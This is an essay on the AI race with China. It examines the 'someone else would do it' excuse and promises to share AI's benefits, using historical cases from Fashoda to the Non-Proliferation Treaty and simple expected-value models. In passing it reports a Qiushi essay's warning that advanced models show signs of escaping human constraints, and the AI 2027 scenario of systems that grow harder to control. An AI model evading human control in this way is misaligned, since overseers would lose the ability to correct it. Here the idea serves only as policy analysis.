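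The French threat to the Nile was therefore largely a response to Britain's own presence in Egypt, and each British precaution seemed to make the next French mission more urgent. In May 1894 Britain leased land to the Congo Free State to block the French route. France protested, and in August it made its own agreement with the Free State that reopened the route. In March 1895 the minister Sir Edward Grey told the Commons that a French advance would be an "unfriendly act". That November the French government approved a mission under Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand. In 1896 Britain began to reconquer the Sudan, partly because it feared the French, but France still sent Marchand. He reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in July 1898. General Kitchener arrived in September with an army that had just killed more than 10,000 Sudanese at Omdurman. France withdrew in November.

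Both governments had considered a third course, in which each side would stop at the posts it already held. A British diplomat proposed this in October 1894, and the French foreign minister, Gabriel Hanotaux, seemed willing. The proposal failed partly because Théophile Delcassé, the minister for the colonies, objected that the French mission would reach the Nile before the British one. Britain also insisted that France recognize an earlier Anglo-German agreement on the region.

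The Nile explains the conquest of the Sudan better than the division of East Africa, which Britain and Germany began in 1886, years before the French missions. Gjersø found in the archives that officials used the strategic argument about the Nile only later, to justify a railway to Lake Victoria whose cost had grown from £1.2 million to £5 million. Their original aims were to check Germany, satisfy local business interests and suppress the slave trade cheaply. Hopkins, in *The Victorians and Africa*, argues that the occupation of Egypt had its causes in Britain and did not set off the scramble for East and West Africa.

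If Gjersø is right, officials took East Africa for one set of reasons and later defended it with a better one. That is a reason to check whether a government was already worried about a rival when it chose its policy, or only raised the rival later to justify the cost.

### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

Suppose the rival really would act. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that nobody should do this research, but points out that someone else will if he refuses. Glover thought such arguments were somehow shabby, but found it hard to say where they went wrong. If the scientist's refusal would change nothing, it is unclear whom it would help.

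One answer is that refusing often does change something, because other people may follow the example. Another is that differences too small to notice can add up. Glover imagined a hundred bandits and a hundred villagers, each villager with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can detect what any single bandit has done, but together the bandits take all the beans. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm.

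Governments that use the worse-rival argument claim more than Glover's scientist did, because they say their replacement would do greater harm. Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. If he turns it down, a more zealous man will take it. If only consequences count, George should accept. Williams objected that this treats George as a mere channel for outcomes, when he has a special responsibility for what he himself does.

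Someone who thinks George should take the job can still limit what the excuse justifies. A man might learn that a violent burglar will rob his neighbour's house that night, and rob it himself that afternoon without hurting anyone. He may have spared his neighbour a beating, but he could have warned her instead, and he has no excuse for keeping the silver. Similarly, the threat of a worse rival could justify a coalition in keeping that rival out, but it would not justify the coalition's leaders in using their position to write trade rules in their own favour.

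The excuse also becomes circular when everyone relies on it. If three companies each build a dangerous system because they expect the other two to build one, their predictions are correct only because all three reason this way. They could all stop if they could trust one another to do so.

The atomic bomb project tested whether scientists who feared a rival would stop work once the rival was no longer a threat. Many of the physicists who built the bomb joined for fear that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany would not, and Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States dropped the bomb on Japan. Advocates of racing to build AI could make their own sincerity easier to test by saying in advance what they would do if their rival dropped out.

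### A worked example

The argument depends on whether racing prevents more expected harm than it adds, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a rival has a 40 percent chance of becoming dominant if a country holds back, but a 20 percent chance if the country races. If the rival's dominance would do 100 units of harm, racing prevents 0.20 × 100 = 20 units of expected harm. But if racing also adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would do 200 units of harm, such as losing control of an AI system, it adds 0.15 × 200 = 30 units. Racing then increases expected harm by 10 units overall.

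More generally, let Δ be the reduction in the chance of the rival's dominance, D the cost of that dominance, q the added chance of catastrophe and C its cost. Racing is worthwhile only if

Δ × D > q × C

In this example the added risk q matters most, because each percentage point of q changes the result by 2 units, while each point of Δ changes it by 1. Racing breaks even when q is 10 points. If q is 5 points, racing is better by 10 units. Two people can therefore agree entirely about how bad the rival is and still disagree about racing, because one expects engineers to keep control of the technology and the other doesn't.

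A third option is an agreement in which both sides accept a slower pace. Suppose this brings the rival's chance of dominance to 25 percent and adds no risk of catastrophe.

| Choice | Chance of rival's dominance | Added chance of catastrophe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back alone | 40% | 0 | 40 |
| Race | 20% | 15 points | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| Agreement that both sides keep | 25% | 0 | 25 |

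The agreement is much the best option if both sides keep it. Let c be the chance that the rival cheats, and suppose that cheating leaves the country where it would have been if it had held back alone. The expected loss is then

25(1 − c) + 40c = 25 + 15c

The agreement is never worse than holding back alone, and in this case it always beats racing. For someone who thinks racing adds only 5 points of risk, the loss from racing is 20 + 10 = 30, so the agreement is better than racing only if c is below one third. Enforcement therefore matters most to people who are least worried about losing control.

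The answer also depends on whose losses one counts. A Kenyan official might rate the harm of Chinese dominance at only 40, because she thinks American dominance would harm Kenya too. If racing adds 5 percentage points of risk, Kenya gains 0.20 × 40 = 8 units from racing and loses 0.05 × 200 = 10. With the same probabilities, the United States gains 20 and loses 10. An American president could therefore be right that racing is good for Americans and still impose a net loss on Kenyans by choosing to race.

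### Would China keep going?

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He attributed this to the technology's enormous economic and military value and the lack of any means of enforcing a stop.

China's plans support the first reason. In 2017 its government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in August 2025 it issued a plan to spread AI through most of the economy. The 2025 plan was mainly about using AI in places like factories and hospitals, not racing to build superintelligence. But a government that wants AI used that widely has good reason to keep improving its models, and it is hard to see why it would stop just because its main competitor had.

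Chinese leaders have also shown some concern about AI's dangers. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following April Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance which warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

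The essay is evidence that officials may discuss this danger openly, and perhaps that senior ones take it seriously, but it doesn't commit China to anything. American companies have published similar warnings for years while building the systems they warned about. Two months earlier, Beijing had dismissed Amodei's plan for a slowdown as a Cold War script. Neither China nor the United States signed September's call for control of frontier AI.

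This record suggests that China would carry on if the democracies stopped alone. It is much weaker evidence about whether China would accept binding limits on both sides. Only Amodei's second reason, the lack of enforcement, counts against a treaty, and it is a reason to work on verification.

Evidence of danger might also change China's mind. A comment on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's essay, asks how Amodei could obtain evidence that would cause China to stop. It points to AI 2027, a scenario in which successive generations of AI systems become harder to control. The early systems are mostly well behaved, so there is nothing alarming to find until a more dangerous one exists. If real systems develop like this, governments would have to agree on limits before they had the proof that would make agreement easy.

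### Would China's lead be worse, and for whom?

Amodei accepts that the most likely victims of the Chinese government's AI are its own citizens. But he thinks that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be "the default outcome within China", and that autocracies could repress their own people even if several countries had equally powerful AI. So an American lead would help the Chinese people only if the coalition used it to restrain their government, which needs a separate justification.

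For everyone else, the fear is conquest. Amodei compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war "between humans and mice". The same mismatch would exist whichever country led, so to meet the second condition he has to show that other countries would be safer if the United States led than if China did. He can point to American courts and elections, and to the allies that the United States has mostly left free to govern themselves, though Venezuelans and Iranians would have reason to doubt him after the events of 2026.

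### Whether racing provokes the rival

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the entente strategy within weeks of Amodei's first essay. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argued that if the West pursues the strategy, this "virtually guarantees that China will too", and both sides will then cut corners on safety. He distinguished an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes. He put AI in the second category because he thought companies were closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it.

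In the worked example, Tegmark thinks that q is very large and that Δ is small, since the rival speeds up as well. He proposed that each country set binding safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and allow only systems that people can control ("tool AI"). He expected countries to do this out of self-interest and coordinate their standards later. The United States and China could then press other countries to adopt similar standards, which would again raise the question of who may decide for others.

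One reader immediately replied that the real disagreement was over which danger is greater, loss of control or permanent dictatorship, and guessed that Amodei thought dictatorship much more likely. Tegmark answered that even someone who feared dictatorship more would be crazy to build a system that nobody could control. His answer is good if control is nearly hopeless, but weaker if the chance of keeping control is, say, nine in ten, because someone who feared dictatorship enough might take that gamble.

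Other readers doubted that tool AI was a plan at all. One complained that since Tegmark defined it as AI that people can control, he was only telling companies to build AI safely. Another pointed out that a harmless assistant could help someone write the code for a dangerous system. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted assistants of that kind. One reader also corrected his slogan that the only winning move is "not to play", saying that the winning move is an agreement. The correction matters because a country can decide alone not to play, and Amodei's objection is aimed at that.

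Critics of Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that his account of a race with China could help cause one. They drew on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had studied how great powers responded to ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, the hole in the ozone layer and AI. Sears found that governments tended to fail when they treated such a threat as a matter of national survival, because each then tried to be stronger than its rivals instead of reducing the danger they shared. On this view, officials who believe that losing the race means the end of their country will race even if nobody is racing them, and will find it very hard to give up part of a lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped they would.

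Sears's cases are suggestive, but governments may talk about national survival and fail to cooperate because they already have a dangerous rival. The ozone treaty also had an advantage that AI lacks, since manufacturers could replace the harmful chemicals fairly cheaply.

China was trying to build its own chip industry years before the United States imposed broad export controls in October 2022. The controls made that effort more urgent, because Chinese companies could no longer count on foreign suppliers, but they also slowed China down by denying it the best chips and equipment. Like Queensland's flag-raising in New Guinea, the controls may delay the rival at first and strengthen its resolve later. Advocates who expect powerful AI within a few years can reasonably say that the delay matters more, but they will have chosen badly if it takes fifteen years.

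### The same argument in Beijing

A Chinese strategist could make the worse-rival argument too. He might write that the United States is ahead in AI and that influential Americans say openly that they want to outclass China militarily and isolate it. In 2026 the United States attacked both Venezuela and Iran. If China stopped, he could argue, the Americans would keep going, so China must press on for its own sake and for the sake of every country that doesn't want to live under American domination.

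His first premise is at least as strong as Amodei's. A country that is behind and stops will almost certainly leave its rival in front, whereas a country that is ahead can slow down for a while and stay ahead, as Amodei accepted in "We Must Pace the Frontier". The leading country can therefore take the first step towards restraint at less risk, and has a weaker excuse for not doing so.

Advocates of the coalition will answer that the two sides differ because American voters can remove a president and Chinese citizens cannot remove Xi. This is a real difference, and it gives Americans a good reason to prefer their own government. It is less persuasive to Brazilians, who can't vote in American elections. They would want to know what each power will let other countries check.

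One power might accept inspectors in its data centres, publish how it tests its models, and promise not to use AI against countries that threaten nobody. If its rival refused to do the same, a Brazilian would have a reason to trust the first power even without admiring its constitution. Such commitments would have to begin before the race ended, since a winner would have little need to keep them. Each government could also state in writing how far it would slow down if the other did, and what inspections it would accept as proof. If one made a fair offer and the other turned it down, the first would have much better grounds for saying that its rival would keep going.

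## The promise to share later

Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join the coalition and share in what it builds. If a lead in AI is as decisive as he expects, the leading states would have to keep that promise when nobody could force them to. Liberal empires and the nuclear powers made similar promises, and their records offer some evidence of how such promises turn out.

### Macaulay's "proudest day"

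On 10 July 1833 the House of Commons debated a bill to renew the East India Company's charter. One clause barred disqualifying Indians from office because of their colour, descent or religion. Opponents replied that Britain could hold India only by keeping Indians out of high posts. The historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay said he could not think of that doctrine without indignation.

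In the speech, collected in his *Miscellaneous Writings and Speeches*, Macaulay said that Indians, once they had European knowledge, might some day demand European institutions. He did not know whether they would, but he promised never to try to prevent or delay it, and said the day it happened would be "the proudest day in English history". He also appealed to self-interest, arguing that Britain would do better if Indians governed themselves and bought British cloth and cutlery than if they remained subjects too poor to buy them.

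Macaulay set no date for admitting Indians to high office. He wanted them to enter it "by slow degrees", when "the fulness of time is come" and India's interest required it, which left the British to judge when that was.

The British were slow to keep even the smaller promise about office. The first Indian joined the senior civil service in 1864, after passing an examination held only in London. In 1878 the viceroy, Lord Lytton, admitted in a confidential minute that officials had started looking for ways around the 1833 act as soon as Parliament passed it. He wrote that they could either openly prohibit Indian candidates or cheat them, and that "we have chosen the least straightforward course". Macaulay was probably sincere, but he died 16 years before Lytton took office.

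### The sacred trust

In 1919 the victors of the First World War had to decide what to do with Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, reproduced by the United Nations, sets out their answer. It calls the development of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" a "sacred trust of civilization" and gives the task to "advanced nations", which would govern as mandatories on the League's behalf. Each mandatory had to report to the League every year, and a permanent commission examined the reports. Indians in 1833 had no such outside body to monitor Macaulay's promise.

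The League's founders sorted the territories by stage of development. Some former Ottoman communities would receive advice and assistance "until such time as they are able to stand alone". For central Africa, South West Africa and the Pacific islands, they mentioned no end to outside rule. They set no dates for any of the territories and did not say who would decide when a people could stand alone.

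In practice the mandatory power usually decided when a mandate ended. Britain found Iraq expensive and sponsored its admission to the League in 1932, although the commission doubted that Iraq was ready. Britain kept its air bases there. France signed a treaty of independence with Syria in 1936, but the French parliament never ratified it, and the last French troops left only in 1946. The 14-year gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in how ready Iraqis and Syrians were for self-government. South Africa held South West Africa, now Namibia, until 1990, although the UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966 and the International Court of Justice declared South Africa's presence illegal in 1971.

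The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty described this way of thinking in *Provincializing Europe* (2000). He writes that Mill's argument about readiness consigned Indians and Africans to an "imaginary waiting room of history" (passage reproduced in the blog post *politics of historicism*, 2007). By that argument, everyone was going to the same place, but some would get there first and the others had to learn to wait.

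"Not yet" is harder to argue with than "never" because people can't answer it just by saying that they have the same rights as anyone else. Their rulers already accept that, but want proof that they are ready, and may lose an empire if they accept the proof. Indian nationalists eventually refused to keep proving their readiness. Independent India gave every adult the vote, and in its first general election, in 1951–52, most of the roughly 173 million registered voters could not read, so by the usual Victorian standards they should have waited much longer.

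A country outside Amodei's coalition would also have to wait, but it could shorten the wait by changing what its government does with AI. This improves on Macaulay's "fulness of time", as long as the existing members are not the only ones who judge whether the country has met the standard.

### Atoms for Peace

Amodei's own precedent is Atoms for Peace. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* of 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear fuel to a new agency under the United Nations. The agency would guard this "bank" of material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and above all electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world". He hoped the contributions would also begin to reduce the stock of material available for bombs. He said the Soviet Union must, of course, take part.

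Eisenhower invited the rival at the start and wanted to hand fuel to an international body. Under Amodei's 2024 plan, the coalition would use the benefits to isolate its main rival until the rival gave in, and it would keep control of what it shared.

The programme that followed was less international than the one the speech had proposed. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but little came of the fuel bank, and the United States did much of its sharing through separate agreements with each country. A document written after the autumn of 1958, which the State Department has published, mentions concern that these bilateral deals were undercutting the agency. It predicts no major change.

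The United States still shared a great deal. *The NRC's International Assistance Program From the Atomic Energy Commission to Today*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists grants for 26 research reactors by 1962, equipment for 19 other countries, and training for hundreds of foreign students. Thirty-three countries signed cooperation agreements, including Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Cuba. In return, they accepted controls meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons.

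The sharing also served American interests. Washington subsidized enriched fuel for American-designed reactors, which helped them outsell foreign designs by two to one. It also put Western Europe first, for trade and Cold War reasons. The power-starved areas got research reactors and training, but hardly any electricity. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, resisted exporting small power reactors because he feared that an accident abroad would kill thousands and damage American prestige. By the early 1970s, American officials described their own assistance programmes as "essentially moribund". South Africa, still the only African country with a working nuclear power station, bought it from France while outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and secretly building bombs.

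### India's test and the new terms

One of the most consequential gifts was CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada supplied to India, along with the heavy water it needed from the United States. The reactor started up in 1960, and according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*, India was extracting plutonium from its spent fuel in 1964. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but the National Security Archive notes that the agreement with Canada had minimal safeguards and that India insisted "peaceful purposes" included explosions. The United States disagreed and had formally warned India on the subject in 1970, according to Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a cable from the American embassy in New Delhi.

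On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful. Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion* recounts that Canada then cut off virtually all nuclear assistance to India. The main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Countries that wanted to buy had no part in writing the common rules for nuclear exports that the group published in 1978.

In the same year, Congress began requiring countries without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear activities under international inspection before they could sign a cooperation agreement with the United States (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*). Today a recipient also needs American approval to enrich or reprocess the material it receives, or to pass it on to anyone else. If it tests a bomb, the United States can demand everything back.

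The new law also affected old promises. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India refused to open all its facilities to inspectors, and the American shipments stopped. Indians complained that Congress had rewritten a contract, while Americans could reply that India had already broken the spirit of an earlier contract. In 1982 the two governments settled the dispute by letting France supply the fuel. Then, in 2006, Congress exempted India from some of the requirements because Washington wanted closer relations, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested more bombs in 1998.

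*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, a 2026 essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, concludes that the United States never really shared nuclear expertise but "leased" it, and could end the lease. The essay applies this to AI, citing the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. The lease comparison is fair for a hosted model. It is less so for the CIRUS reactor, because Canada could stop helping India but couldn't take the reactor away, and India ran it until 2010.

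### The non-proliferation bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was a larger bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In Article IV, the parties recognized an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and agreed to help one another with equipment and knowledge. In Article VI, they promised to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline for it.

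Governments have partly kept the first promise. The IAEA helps poorer countries use nuclear techniques in medicine and farming, and inspections make it safer for suppliers to sell reactors. But developing countries complained from the start that the agency focused its attention and money on inspections instead of assistance. The suppliers also still decide what to sell.

The record on disarmament is worse, though the number of nuclear warheads has fallen a lot. The world had about 70,000 in 1986. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Swedish research institute SIPRI, estimates that it had 12,187 in January 2026. But SIPRI expects the number to start rising again. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and all five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are modernizing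 their forces.

The countries without nuclear weapons could once press the nuclear powers by threatening to let the treaty lapse. It was to last 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers supported a ban on nuclear tests and a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Diplomats completed the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, and the Middle East still has no such zone. The countries without nuclear weapons had given up their strongest threat before the nuclear powers had done what they promised.

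Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 the review failed for the third consecutive time, mainly over a sentence about Iran. But Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear powers had also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deleted passages included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The United States and China, though rivals, both benefited from that deletion.

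### Why a sincere promise can fail

A simple model explains much of this history. Suppose that keeping a promise to share would cost the leading state T, and that breaking it would cost c, in lost allies, trade or reputation. A leader that looks only to its own interest will keep the promise as long as

c ≥ T

Suppose T is 10. Before the leader becomes dominant, it needs other countries' chip factories, bases and votes, so c is 12. It would save 10 and lose 12 by breaking the promise, so it keeps its word. Once it is dominant, it needs those countries much less. They are less able to punish a breach, and c falls to 3. The leader now gains 7 by breaking the promise, even if it was sincere when it made it.

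Pakistan experienced something like this fall in c. During the 1980s it helped the United States arm the Afghans who were fighting the Soviet army. Under American law, aid could continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and presidents did so until 1989, despite growing doubts. The Soviet army left Afghanistan that year. In 1990 the president declined to certify, and Washington stopped the delivery of 28 fighter aircraft for which Pakistan had already paid hundreds of millions of dollars. The end of the war was not the only reason, since Pakistan's weapons programme had also advanced, but it meant that the United States had much less to lose by the decision.

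The political scientist James Fearon analysed such cases in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), which asks why states fight costly wars when some peaceful bargain would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break it. He gives the example of Finland in 1939. Stalin demanded some small islands near Leningrad, and the Finns might have been willing to give them up to avoid war. But the islands would have strengthened the Soviet Union in the next dispute, and nothing could stop Stalin from asking for more.

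Support for an AI coalition is a concession of this kind, because it helps to create the dominance that makes the promise easy to break. Suppose that joining costs a country 4, perhaps because it gives up cheap Chinese data centres, and that the benefits it hopes for later are worth 8. If r is the probability that the leader keeps its promise, the country gains on average only if

8r > 4

so r must be above one half. A government that trusts the United States less than that should decline, even if the Americans are sincere and both countries would gain from a promise they could rely on.

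The problem is worse between rivals. Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China a guarantee of non-interference once it was clear the United States would win. By then China would have little power to enforce the guarantee. Chinese leaders who foresaw this might prefer to take risks earlier, while they could still resist.

### Three things to share

How believable the promise is depends on what the leader would share. It could share products and income, such as medicines, cheap AI services and a portion of the profits. It could also share access, so that others can use advanced models and chips for their own purposes. Or it could give others a vote on the rules, including what companies may build, who gets access and when the sharing starts.

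Malaria drugs, chips and votes differ in T. Once a company has developed a malaria drug, making more is cheap, so T might be 2, and a dominant leader would keep its promise even with c at 3. Chips are scarce, and a country that has them can compete with the leader or misuse them, as happened with the CIRUS reactor. Giving the other members a vote could hurt the leader most, since they might overrule it on something it cares about.

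Research on sharing AI's benefits mostly covers the first two. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarizes a report from the research organization GovAI and distinguishes between sharing resources, access and profits. One motive they and their colleagues found in calls for sharing is "technological self-determination", which a shipment of medicines would not provide. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing*, a 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, recommends sharing some power over the most capable systems as well.

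The coalition proposals offer far more of the first two than of the third.

| Proposal | Products and income | Models and chips | A vote on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Peaceful benefits for a wide group of countries | Joint development with close allies | Close allies act as a check; nothing for the wider group |
| Amodei, 2024 | Benefits for countries that support the strategy | Not specified | None mentioned |
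| Anthropic, May 2026 | American AI for sale | Access for paying customers | None mentioned |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Faster spread of benefits among members, and perhaps to developing countries | Chips shared freely among members | Members coordinate, but he gives no voting rule |

None of them commits the leading states to share income. In his June essay, Amodei suggests that a government could pay for a basic income for its own people by taxing AI companies or capital gains. But if AI took over call-centre work in Manila, the profits and the tax on them might both be in the United States. His macroeconomic goal for the coalition is to coordinate such policies, which would not require any country to send money to another.

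*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) questions whether a company's home country has the only legitimate claim to its profits, since the value of AI may also depend on foreign workers, data, minerals and public research. It lists royalties, taxes where the income arises, and internationally governed funds among the possible responses, without choosing one.

Other authors treat sharing as part of a trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing could persuade countries behind the frontier to join a safety treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led project whose members could use its model through a central service and adapt it for local needs. A footnote gives a moral reason for sharing with poorer countries too, and adds that misuse of AI there could harm rich countries. The second reason is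 probably more dependable, because it would survive a change of government in Washington. But the project's leader would run the service centrally and could switch it off.

### Raising the cost of breaking the promise

The coalition's founders could design their promises so that c stays high, or so that less depends on it.

The simplest way to secure a promise to share later is to set a date. In 1916 Congress promised the Philippines independence as soon as it had a stable government. President Wilson told Congress in 1920 that the Filipinos had met this condition, but his successor sent a mission, which reported that they were not ready. In 1934 Congress replaced the condition with a timetable that led to independence on 4 July 1946, and the United States kept to it despite a world war and a Japanese occupation. By 1934 American farmers also favored independence because they wanted to be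 rid of competition from Philippine sugar. Still, a president could delay independence in 1921 by commissioning a report, while delaying it in 1946 would have meant breaking a law. A coalition could similarly promise to open its models to every qualifying country within, say, two years of their release to members.

A third party could also hold assets as security. If the leader deposited something worth 8 that it would forfeit by breaking its promise, c after dominance would rise from 3 to 11, which is more than T. Eisenhower's fuel bank would instead have put the shared material itself beyond the donors' reach. A modest version in Kazakhstan finally received its first fuel in 2019. The IAEA owns this reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which is meant for countries whose supply has failed. For AI, a neutral body could hold shares in the leading companies, or copies of models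 that it would release to members on agreed terms.

Companies could also bind themselves before they know who will win. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposed contract under which an AI company agrees in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. A company gives up little by signing while such profits are unlikely, and a court could enforce the contract later.

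Recipients could also vote on when the sharing begins. This would answer Chakrabarty's complaint most directly, because those told to wait would help decide when the wait ends. Their influence would depend heavily on the voting rules. The review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, work by consensus, so every country has a say, but the nuclear powers can block any text that would bind them.

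A promise to share is harder to take back when the computing capacity is abroad. If the leader reneged, a country that hosted a data centre and a copy of the model would lose future upgrades but keep what it had, as India kept the CIRUS reactor. This would not help much if the chips had a remote off switch. The leader would also have good reason to worry about sharing this way, since India used CIRUS to make plutonium for a bomb. The coalition could limit that danger by having inspectors in the data centres and keeping the most dangerous models out of them.

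Most of these devices are weak against a state powerful enough to ignore everyone else, because it could seize the deposit, disregard the court and threaten members into voting its way. The devices work best if the lead is large but not overwhelming, and founders who want to be believed should transfer as much as they safely can before they pull ahead. In the earlier example, a country that received half of its expected benefits on joining would recover its cost of 4 immediately, so it could join without trusting the leader.

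### Some sharing or none

Defenders can reply that critics are comparing the coalition with an ideal. Without the coalition, most countries would have no promise and would get the products only as fast as companies chose to sell them. A poor country that gets a malaria cure without a vote is much better off than one that gets neither. If every recipient had to be given a vote first, the leading states might refuse to form a coalition.

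The American AIDS programme PEPFAR supports this reply. Since 2003 it has paid for treatment in dozens of poor countries, and the US government credits it with saving about 25 million lives. Those countries had no vote on the programme and no right to it, but no one who cared about the patients would have delayed the drugs until their governments had a say in running it. In January 2025 a new president froze foreign aid, and clinics in Africa turned people away within days. The government soon issued a waiver for life-saving treatment, though many services stayed shut. A year's supply of drugs in local warehouses would have protected those patients without delaying the programme or giving anyone a vote.

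Even a vague promise can be worth having. Indian nationalists such as Dadabhai Naoroji quoted the 1833 act, and later Lytton's minute, to show that Britain had broken its word. This embarrassed British governments, which raised c a little, but India did not become independent until 114 years after Macaulay's speech.
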